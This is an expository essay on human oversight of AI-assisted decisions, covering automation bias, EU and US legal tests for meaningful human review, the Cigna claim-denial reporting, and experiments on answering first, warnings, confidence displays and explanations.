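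Even when each approved item can be undone, undoing them one by one may not be worth the effort. Aghion and Tirole consider an arrangement in which a subordinate acts first and the boss can stop him later at a cost, so she intervenes only when the loss is larger than that cost. Suppose a programmer has accepted 200 of her agent's design choices, each of which will add an hour of maintenance and take two hours to undo. She is right to leave each one alone, but together they will add 200 hours of maintenance that she could have avoided by choosing differently at the start.

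Taking a task back from AI also requires people who can do it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that once AI has replaced human expertise in a public office, lost capability and sunk costs limit the office's ability to reverse the change. A right to withdraw is therefore most useful in the early months, while staff can still do the work, although nobody has a reason to use it yet.

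### Will the results give it away?

Outcomes can expose a lean that no reviewer saw. If the spending limit rises by 64%, the company's accounts will show it within months.

A lean in valuations is harder to detect from feedback. Suppose that sale prices typically differ from a correct valuation by 10%, because some sellers are in a hurry and some buyers pay extra for a home they like. After *n* sales, the average difference has a standard error of 10%/√*n*, so a 1% lean reaches two standard errors only after 400 sales. If 20 of the homes sell each year, that takes 20 years. A 10% lean would reach the same threshold after four sales. Sale prices therefore reveal large leans first, which a reviewer with a 5% tolerance would probably have caught anyway.

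The outcome also has to be independent of the AI. If sellers base their asking prices on the system's valuations, anchoring may pull sale prices up too, and the valuations will look accurate. The recruiter lacks this evidence altogether, because she can see how the people she hired turned out but not how the 140th applicant would have done. The farming cooperative can't learn from its harvests whether yield per hectare was the right measure.

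So feedback answers the argument when results arrive quickly, in large numbers, and from a source that the AI hasn't influenced.

### Do the errors cancel?

They do if their causes are unrelated, which is why the noisier system did less damage to the bank's total. But it takes very little shared error to undo this. If each error has standard deviation *σ* and any two errors have correlation *ρ*, the typical error in the total is

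*σ* × √(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

If the valuations of the 400 homes are each typically off by $12,500 and the errors are uncorrelated, the typical error in the total is $250,000. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about $1.6 million. One model that values every home from the same data could easily make errors this correlated, for example by misjudging how a new railway line affects values across a whole district.

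Using several systems should help if they really are unrelated. Giving different reviewers different systems should also help, although each reviewer might then defer to her own.

Errors that cancel out in the total can still do harm. Suppose the system values homes in rich districts 2% too high and homes in poor districts 2% too low. If the two groups of homes have the same total value, the bank's overall figure is correct, but the bank may still lend too little to people in the poor districts.

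### Has the person chosen to delegate?

The most serious objection is that there may be nothing to reveal. People delegate decisions all the time. A programmer who lets her agent name the variables hasn't lost control of her work, and a bank may reasonably prefer an AI system's biased valuations to paying for 400 surveys.

In organisational theory, a zone of indifference is the range of instructions that a person carries out without deliberation. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents that comply too readily, but it also applies to a programmer who doesn't care what her variables are called.

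A person reviewing an AI's design choices one at a time may be indifferent about each of 200 small choices but care a great deal that together they tie the product to one supplier. Her indifference about each choice doesn't justify ignoring their combined effect. To delegate the choices knowingly, she has to know roughly what she is giving up by accepting all of them.

Tomašev and colleagues' account of delegation includes a transfer of authority and responsibility, clear boundaries and some way of establishing trust. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats how much authority to give a recommendation as a separate decision from the recommendation itself. It proposes basing that decision mainly on externally validated evidence and the risks involved, rather than on the AI's stated confidence.

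When people delegate to a system knowing that it is biased, the objection about consent no longer applies, but the bias remains. If a bank knows that its system values homes 1% too high and uses it anyway, the total is still $1 million too high, although the bank can allow for the error.

### What the record would have to contain

An approval log can look the same whether people knowingly delegated decisions to the AI or gradually came to defer to it. To tell the difference, an organisation would have to record more than which items were accepted.

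| Question | Knowing delegation | Accumulated deference |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the AI this authority? | A named person, on a date before the approvals began | Nobody, since the authority grew out of the approvals |
| What are its limits? | A limit on the total or on movement from a fixed starting point | A tolerance for each item |
| Which options were there? | What the AI ranked, filtered out or made the default | Only what the reviewer saw |
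| Why trust it? | Tests against outside evidence | Its confidence, or a long run of approvals |
| What happened to the total? | Someone looked at it and renewed or withdrew the authority | Nobody looked |

The entry on options follows Bader's suggestion that companies record what a system ranked, filtered, summarised or presented as the default. It would let the recruiter's manager find and read the 140th application.

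A director might sign a delegation policy without reading it, just as a reviewer might approve an output without checking it. The organisation's deference to the AI would then have accumulated without a deliberate decision, despite the signed policy. The reviewer's written reasons don't settle the matter either, since they may not mention the AI, as most of the farming analysts' reasons didn't.

A coin flip like the one in the farming trial would measure how much real authority the AI has by showing how far the result moves when the AI's lean changes. The result would move just as far if the person in charge had knowingly delegated the decision, but in that case she should have expected it to. An organisation could ask her beforehand which parts of the result the AI will settle and how far they could move, then compare her answer with the measurement. For example, a manager has delegated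 knowingly if she says that the system sets the valuations and that another lean could shift the total by $1 million, but she has deferred without knowing it if she believes that she valued 400 homes herself, with some help.

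## What the law asks of a human who signs off

Some laws apply only when a machine makes a decision on its own, so a person's approval can exempt a decision from them. Applicants in the EU have certain rights when a bank's software refuses loans automatically, but they may lose those rights if an employee approves each refusal. Courts and regulators have therefore had to decide how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as automated.

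### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

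The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer. European data protection authorities anticipated this, and said in 2018 guidance that a "token gesture" is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. If the bank's employee signs refusals but can't overrule the software, Article 22 still applies.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a harder case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to make their payments. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked about the score, the agency replied that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

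The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody disputed that software produced the scores or that Article 22 covers refusals of credit, so the argument was about whether a score could be a decision. The court relied on the German court's description, in which a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The law firm TLT notes that the court also wanted to close a gap. If Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA, the agency would have no duty under that article to explain the score, even though it was the one that knew how the score worked.

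In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority over the loan, but the court also considered who had real authority. A loan officer's signature on the refusal can't undo an automated decision that someone else has already made. Bristows's *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the applicant never invokes it.

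The judgment does not define "strongly". Suppose a lender refuses 98 of 100 applicants with poor scores. Its staff may be copying the score, or they may have read every file and found the same missed payments that lowered it. The refusal rate is good evidence of reliance only if someone also knows what the staff would have decided without the score. The court also did not ban credit scoring. According to Michalsons, another law firm, it sent the case back to the German court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

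### A duty to enable awareness

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

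Article 14 is more specific than Article 22, but awareness of automation bias is a weak defence against it. Explaining the errors beforehand only partly helped in Skitka's experiment. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A supplier could probably satisfy much of it with a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and an override button, even if reviewers almost never pressed the button.

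The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In most cases the organisation can't act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. Separate checks matter because a second crew member working alongside the first made no measurable difference in Skitka's study. But two people who check the same suggested match separately can still both be anchored by it.

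The version of the Act that the EU passed in 2024 applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The date that applies to a particular employer or hospital depends on whether, and in what form, the proposal was adopted.

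### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

Two American states have rules about human reviewers that take effect on 1 January 2027, but they take opposite approaches. California's rules apply only where technology substantially replaces human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a decision falls outside those rules if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

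Colorado's law covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision about someone, such as whether to hire them. Under the statute, quoted in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. An employer is therefore not exempt merely because a recruiter has the final say.

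The state's Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, an output is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided, including that she:

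- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the AI's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to carry out her own review
- had the expertise to carry it out

Evidence that the employer's decision was inconsistent with the AI's output also counts.

In one example from the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but she can probably rebut it if she can produce evidence of her review. She can't rebut it if she hires the top name on the AI's list without looking at anything else.

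In an earlier draft, the presumption applied only if the decision also agreed with the output. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption every time. The version Staney quotes doesn't obviously help such a reviewer, since seeing the score appears to be enough to trigger the presumption.

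Crenshaw is right that agreement is poor evidence of influence. Suppose a recruiter would agree with the AI about 80 of 100 candidates if she never saw its scores, and agrees about 90 when she does. If the scores never push her away from the AI's view, they changed the result for 10 candidates. A presumption that covers all 90 agreements is then wrong about 80 of them, at least if influence means a different result. (The statute also counts "meaningfully altering" how someone makes the decision, which could cover more.)

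But a rejected candidate cannot prove that she was one of the 10. Usually nobody has recorded what the recruiter thought before seeing the score, and only the employer could have arranged for such a record. It seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the party that can create the evidence, as long as honest reviewers can meet it without much effort.

The evidence Colorado accepts is better at showing that a manager put effort into a review than that she judged independently. None of the items in Staney's account requires her to form her own view before seeing the output. In August the Department of Law was considering two standards. One listed a judgement recorded before the output became available as evidence that the output had not influenced the decision. The other emphasised independent analysis, expertise and authority, and Crenshaw reports that the department chose it for its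 October draft. A manager could see a score of 91, read the work samples looking for signs of talent, and truthfully document a substantial review. Most of the analysts in the farming trial had the expertise, the authority and plenty of other information, but the coin flips still determined most of their choices.

The requirement of reasonable time may be more effective. A recruiter who needs five minutes for each of 200 applications needs almost 17 hours in total. If her employer's records show that she finished in two hours, the employer would have to explain how she reviewed each application in 36 seconds.

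### What follows from the presumption

If the employer can't rebut the presumption, the law covers the tool and gives a rejected candidate several rights. According to Staney, the employer must explain the tool's role within 30 days of the decision and answer a request for more information within 15 days; if the candidate asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist". The rules also specify when a company may decline such a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

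The department's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required the first explanation to describe the human reviewer's role as well as the AI's. In its example, an employer tells a candidate that an automated score had the same weight as her interviewers' scores. This explanation could be accurate and still mislead her, because if the interviewers gave nearly everyone 7 out of 10 while the AI's scores ranged from 2 to 9, the AI's scores determined almost the whole ranking.

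Colorado's presumption has limited force for now. It determines whether the law covers the tool, but doesn't establish that anyone discriminated. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. On 3 December Staney described the rules as adopted but not yet final. He also reported that a court order had paused enforcement until two weeks after a ruling in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. xAI had filed the suit in April against the law's predecessor, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

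### 300,000 denials in two months

American health insurers generally need a doctor's judgement before they refuse to pay for care as medically unnecessary. In March 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for The Capitol Forum and ProPublica that doctors at the insurer Cigna signed such denials in batches. A system called PxDx first compared each claim with a list of tests and the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for them, and flagged mismatches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

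At that rate, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000. One minute on each would have taken 5,000 hours. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so paying closer attention at that speed would not have made this a review.

Cigna rejected the reporting as biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as simple sorting technology that speeds up payment for routine tests, and said it did not deny anyone care because doctors used it after treatment. The reply has some force, since reviewing a claim that lacks a diagnosis on the list may take very little medical judgement, and a fixed list is easier to inspect than an AI model. But a patient whose claim fails may have to pay the bill, and if no judgement is necessary, the doctor's signature seems to add only compliance with a rule that requires one.

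Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed, without deciding whether their allegations were true.

### Does a duty to review make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and overriding only those. The policies then legitimise flawed algorithms, he argued, because an agency can answer doubts about a tool by promising that a human will check it. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that human, as they did in Elish's cases.

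Suppose a welfare office wants to buy software that wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants as fraudsters. Officials who would otherwise reject it as too inaccurate might buy it if caseworkers have to review its output, assuming they will catch the mistakes. If the caseworkers catch a fifth of them, the office still wrongly accuses 8% of honest claimants, whom it would not have accused this way without the software. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan.

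His first criticism is too sweeping as a general claim about people, because the endoscopists who examined colorectal lesions were usually right when they overruled a real AI system. But his second criticism holds whenever officials assume that oversight works without testing it, even if oversight does work in some cases. A signature or a job title doesn't justify that assumption.

Defenders of these duties can reply that catching errors is only part of the purpose. A duty to review also gives an affected person someone to appeal to, who can consider information the software didn't have. If the law dropped the duty because reviewers perform badly, a claimant might have nobody to tell that the "undeclared income" in her account was a refund. Even a caseworker who is poor at spotting errors unaided could understand that explanation and change the decision.

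This is a good argument for human review after a complaint, but it gives much less support to a signature on every decision beforehand, when the reviewer has heard nothing from the claimant. Even an appeal works only if the claimant can use it. In *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on Colorado's rules, Kerry Thornhill argues that claimants must be able to identify the grounds for a decision, investigate what might be wrong and raise an objection that matters. Many people never appeal. According to the 2023 reporting, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so even if every appeal succeeded, 95% of any wrong denials would stand.

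The person hearing the appeal may also anchor on the original result. Colorado's ban on AI assistance should help, but it may not prevent this if the reviewer knows about the company's earlier rejection.

### One decision or many

Most of these rules judge human involvement one decision at a time. A few also take account of patterns:

| Rule | Single decision | Pattern across decisions |
|---|---|---|
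| GDPR Article 22 | Protects each person from a solely automated decision | In SCHUFA, lenders' usual response to poor scores helped show that the score was the decision |
| EU AI Act | Lets the reviewer disregard or reverse an output | Requires suppliers to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life |
| California | Tests whether a person analysed the output and could change the decision | Not part of the test for human involvement |
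| Colorado | Presumes influence if the employer reviewed the output | In the August draft, developers' instructions should cover analysis of aggregate data where appropriate |

The bank employee who approved 400 valuations, each 1% too high, would have little trouble passing the single-decision tests. She had the authority and presumably the expertise to reject any of them, and she could document her review of every home. The $1 million error would appear only if someone compared the whole set with an independent source, which monitoring the system's performance may not include.

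Individual rights can't easily fill the gap. A rejected job applicant may learn her own score and the reasons for it, and get a person to reconsider them, but she won't learn that the same system took two points off everyone who had changed careers. If those applicants appeal separately, each reviewer may find the two-point deduction defensible.

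## Slowing the reviewer down: own answer first, warnings and explanations

Even when a law requires employers to give reviewers enough time, reviewers can spend all of it looking for reasons to agree with the AI. Designers have therefore tried adding friction to the approval screen, which means deliberately making a quick response slower or harder. The effect depends on which response becomes harder. People checking emissions figures rejected fewer claims when they had to type a correction to reject one. The designs in this table are meant to make people think before they accept a claim.

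| Design | What the reviewer does | What it is meant to interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer first | Records an answer before seeing the AI's | Anchoring on the AI's answer |
| Delay | Waits for the output to appear | Accepting on a first impression |
| Output on request | Clicks to see the suggestion | Getting advice before starting to think |
| Warning | Reads a notice about a possible error or danger | Approving by habit |
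| Confidence display | Sees how sure the AI is | Trusting every output equally |
| Explanation | Follows the AI's reasons or evidence | Accepting because checking takes too long |
| Case for each side | Compares arguments for and against each option | Deciding after hearing only one case |

Confidence displays and explanations mostly add information, which helps only if the reviewer stops to use it. None of these designs can force a reviewer to think, because someone required to answer first can enter whatever comes to mind, and someone required to wait 30 seconds can spend the time on something else.

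### The original case for cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing makes reviewers think before accepting an answer, for example by having them record their own before they see the AI's. Doctors used it before AI researchers did, through checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and rules that make a doctor rule out an alternative. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether it would also reduce over-reliance on AI. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI suggested the swaps, but it picked the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals.

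In the ordinary designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the cognitive forcing designs, they had to either answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before the suggestion and explanation appeared. The table shows how well participants chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
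| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI's suggestion for a meal was wrong, cognitive forcing recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost, but they still did much worse than people without AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people record their own answer first over simply making them wait.

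The overall result is less encouraging. A rise of 19 points on a quarter of the meals should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points, but it rose by only one. Cognitive forcing therefore seems to have lowered accuracy on the other meals, from about 72% to 67%. That loss is only an estimate from rounded averages, but it matters a good deal for anyone deciding whether to use these designs. Let *p* be the share of outputs the AI gets wrong, *G* the accuracy that friction gains on those outputs and *H* the accuracy it loses on the rest. Friction raises overall accuracy when

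*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

These designs raise accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lower it by 5 when the AI is right, so they improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If it were wrong 5% of the time, they would lower accuracy by nearly four points. They might still be worthwhile where a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary correction.

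The experiment also provides weaker evidence that people dislike cognitive forcing than its reputation suggests. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64, but they did not trust them significantly less and were not significantly less willing to use them. The stronger evidence is that people who liked or trusted a system more did worse when its suggestions were wrong, but this correlation could simply mean that people who trust a system follow it.

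### Answering before the AI does

A more recent experiment, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), found a larger benefit and a smaller cost. Yan randomly assigned 240 student teachers in China to answer before seeing AI advice, to see the advice first or to work without AI. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One scenario described a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice treated the student's silence as a lack of engagement.

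When the advice was misleading, student teachers who answered before seeing it matched the experts' plan and reason 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. They copied the entire misleading recommendation 25.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the advice-first group. When the advice was sound, the two groups did about equally well (65.2% and 66.2%). Answering first seemed to remove most of the harm from bad advice, since student teachers who did so performed about as well as those without AI.

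A gain of 16 points and a loss of 1 would make answering first worthwhile even if the AI were wrong only 6% of the time. But the confidence interval includes a loss of about ten points on sound advice, which would raise that threshold to nearly 40%. The experiment is much better evidence that answering first protects people from bad advice than that it does no harm when the advice is good.

Answering first did appear to lower physicians' scores in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), where the AI was very good. Seventy American physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4 that scored 87% alone. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85%. Those who began with their own assessment scored 75% before consulting it and 82% afterwards. The difference between the two groups' final scores was not significant. But on the final diagnosis and next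 steps, the parts that would affect a patient most, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

In that trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but judging by the transcripts, it doesn't seem to have always done so. The physicians' answers may therefore have anchored the AI's. A reviewer who wants a second opinion should not give the AI her first answer, because she can learn very little from its agreement if it has already seen what she thinks.

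People who record their own answer first can still change it after seeing the AI's. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw an accurate AI's suggestions. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of 499 disagreements, and 96% of those final diagnoses were correct. Over 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their errors and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones. The radiologists who read knee scans also answered first, but they kept their own answer in 87% of disagreements. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI first, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to the order.

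### Heart sounds and a failing AI

The experiments so far used an AI whose error rate stayed the same. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people would notice an AI getting worse, and whether answering first would help. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 37.5% were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal.

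The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had gone wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before the recording played. The other half classified each sound themselves, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own.

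Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. When the AI was right 90% of the time, participants were less accurate than the AI. From the second block on, they caught some of its errors and did better than it did, but consulting it still made them less accurate than people were before they saw its answer.

In the last block, every AI suggestion was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants' scores were also their catch rates, the share of wrong suggestions they rejected. Those who answered first scored 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance, while those who saw the AI first scored 65%.

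The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.037), but with 24 people in each group, the gap in the last block alone could be due to chance, so this doesn't establish that answering first made people worse. The reported averages and spreads give a plausible range for that gap, from about 27 points worse to 2 points better for the group that answered first. The researchers had predicted a benefit, but any benefit was probably small.

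Participants could still recognise heart sounds. In the group that answered first, participants' accuracy before they saw the AI's answer did not fall significantly over the four blocks, although their confidence did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who kept disagreeing with an AI they believed to be 96% accurate began to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

This was reasonable given what they had been told. Suppose a participant knows that she is right 75% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, she should expect the AI to be right in 89% of their disagreements, so she should usually defer to it. But she should expect to disagree with it on only about three recordings in ten, and in the last block she would disagree on seven or eight. The frequency of the disagreements was the best sign of a fault, and someone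 judging one recording at a time could easily miss it. When the researchers asked afterwards about the experiment in general, only 12.5% of participants mentioned that reliability had fallen. When they asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% did.

The evidence that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI is fairly thin. Their initial confidence had fallen significantly by the third block, and their trust only by the fourth. But they rated their confidence on every recording and their trust only twice per block, so a fall in trust was harder to detect. Across both groups, confidence ratings given after seeing the AI's output fell by 0.35 on a five-point scale from the first block to the last, and trust fell by 0.37. The study also had no group whose AI stayed reliable, so tiredness could also explain the loss of confidence.

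The trial has other limits. The blocks always came in the same order, and because the last block had mismatched pictures, it is impossible to tell how much of its result came from the AI's errors. Few real systems would drop from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a physician would normally know more about the patient. Nearly half the participants had no professional experience, though experience did not seem to affect the results.

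In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs also failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Answering first probably works best when a reviewer can settle a disagreement with the AI by returning to the evidence. For example, a student teacher can reread the scenario and find that the quiet student took notes. But someone who thinks she heard a murmur may be no surer after replaying the recording.

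Even when recording an answer first doesn't improve decisions, it lets you measure how well people do without the AI, which a delay does not. The researchers knew that participants could do better without the AI only because half of them had written down their own answers first.

### Traffic lights and confidence figures

A reviewer who doubts herself may need better information about the AI more than extra time. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test, along with a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied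 the ratings.

Physicians who got the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14-point drop that ChatGPT's mistakes caused among AI-trained physicians in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

The 7.6 points are an average over three cases with wrong advice and three with sound advice, so the effects on the two kinds add up to 15.2. If the nudge made no difference on sound advice, it raised scores on wrong advice by about 15 points. If it made physicians so wary that they lost 5 points on sound advice, it raised scores on wrong advice by about 20. The overall score would be the same either way, so it can't show which happened. But with an AI that was wrong in one case in twenty, a loss of 5 points on sound advice would far outweigh a gain of 20 on wrong advice.

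The study also cannot show how much of the gain came from slowing physicians down, because the traffic light gave them new information about each case: whether three other models rated the recommendation highly. If those models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the physician would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and would presumably be more likely to accept it.

The benchmark figure could also mislead. The heart-sound participants had a similar figure, 96%, and Schlicker and colleagues suspect that it led them to overestimate an AI that was failing. A reviewer can use a single accuracy figure to judge how much to trust the system on average, in the conditions where it was tested, but she usually needs to know which outputs to doubt.

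A confidence display can show her that, if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong. Suppose the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs. If it reports 95% confidence every time, the figure is accurate on average but useless for finding the errors. If it reports 60% on 100 outputs that contain 40 of the errors, and 99% on the rest, a reviewer could catch 80% of the errors by carefully checking only those 100.

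However, people may not act on such a figure. In the meals experiment, adding the AI's confidence to its explanation made no significant difference, although participants saw the figure only when the AI was uncertain.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation can make people more likely to accept a wrong output, because they may take it as a sign of competence without working through it. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

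Suppose an AI extracts a company's emissions from a 200-page report. It could explain that it looked for the relevant table, selected the correct year and converted the units, but a reviewer would have to redo the whole task to check this. If the AI instead gave a page number and highlighted the figure, she would learn less about how it got its answer, but she could check the answer in 20 seconds.

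In the earlier example of checking commands, a four-minute check wasn't worth making because it saved only three minutes of repairs. An explanation that cut the check to two minutes would make it worthwhile. This would work without the reviewer becoming more conscientious.

*AI Watchdog* reports that complete solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers more than partial solutions, which leave people to work out the rest. Partial solutions still reduced that reliance compared with no explanation. This fits the idea that effort is the obstacle to checking, since a complete solution is usually easier to check than a partial one.

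Links to sources can help for the same reason. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources. The AI did not explain how each source supported its answer. A reviewer who sees links may become more confident in an answer without opening any of them.

Reviewers may have no quick way to check the AI's output on some tasks. A pathologist, for example, can't easily verify an estimate of tumour cells without making her own, however well the AI describes the image. On such tasks, an explanation is more likely to persuade the reviewer than to help her find an error.

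### Arguments for each side

On a judgement call, an entirely correct explanation may still mislead because it may give reasons for only one option, as the agent's explanation did in the farming trial.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes an alternative called Evaluative AI, which Miller proposed in 2023. The system gives the evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. In the farming trial, the agent would have given the strengths and weaknesses of both measures of productivity.

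This addresses the farming problem more directly than a delay would, but it wouldn't remove the agent's influence. The agent still decides which options to list and how well to argue for each. An agent that favors one measure could write three strong paragraphs for it and one perfunctory sentence for the other. Repeating the coin flips with a two-sided agent would show how much influence remained. If the agent's lean moved analysts by 20 percentage points instead of 72, the format would have removed most of that influence.

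A simpler approach is to ask the reviewer what the AI has taken for granted. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. Before judging the AI's draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind its plan, a second had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, a third had to do both, and a control group did neither.

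The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort. But participants found the "what if" question more helpful, which is a reason not to choose a design based on users' preferences. Answering both questions worked no better than answering only the one about assumptions.

### Who benefits, at what cost and for how long

People who enjoy demanding mental work may benefit most from being slowed down. In the meals experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of these people who found the best complete swap from 2% to 11%. Among people who enjoyed such work less, the share rose from 3% to 6%, not a significant change. But both groups improved by a similar amount on the easier question of which ingredient to remove, so the evidence for a difference between them is not strong.

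*Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers using AI for ideas, found that those who trusted AI most were the least willing to accept friction. One participant, who copied AI output word for word when there was no friction, rejected the friction outright. If an organisation lets reviewers turn friction off, those who would benefit most from it may therefore be the most likely to do so.

The time a reviewer loses to these delays depends mainly on how often they occur. A 30-second delay on each of 200 commands takes 100 minutes out of a programmer's day, whereas the same delay on five deletions takes two and a half minutes. In *From Tool to Teammate*, physicians who answered first averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's output first. That difference was not significant, but it rose to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded participants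 who hadn't followed the instructions.

Friction can also move work instead of adding to it. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) asked 398 people to write an essay and then find errors in AI-generated passages about the same sources. For some, the AI would write text only after they had stated a position and given a reason for it. They spent longer on the essay than people with an ordinary chatbot but less time on the passages, and their total time was not significantly different. Another group had to wait equally long whatever they wrote. This group was about as good at spotting flawed passages but took longer, which suggests that early thinking saved the first group some time later. The researchers recruited the waiting group separately, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

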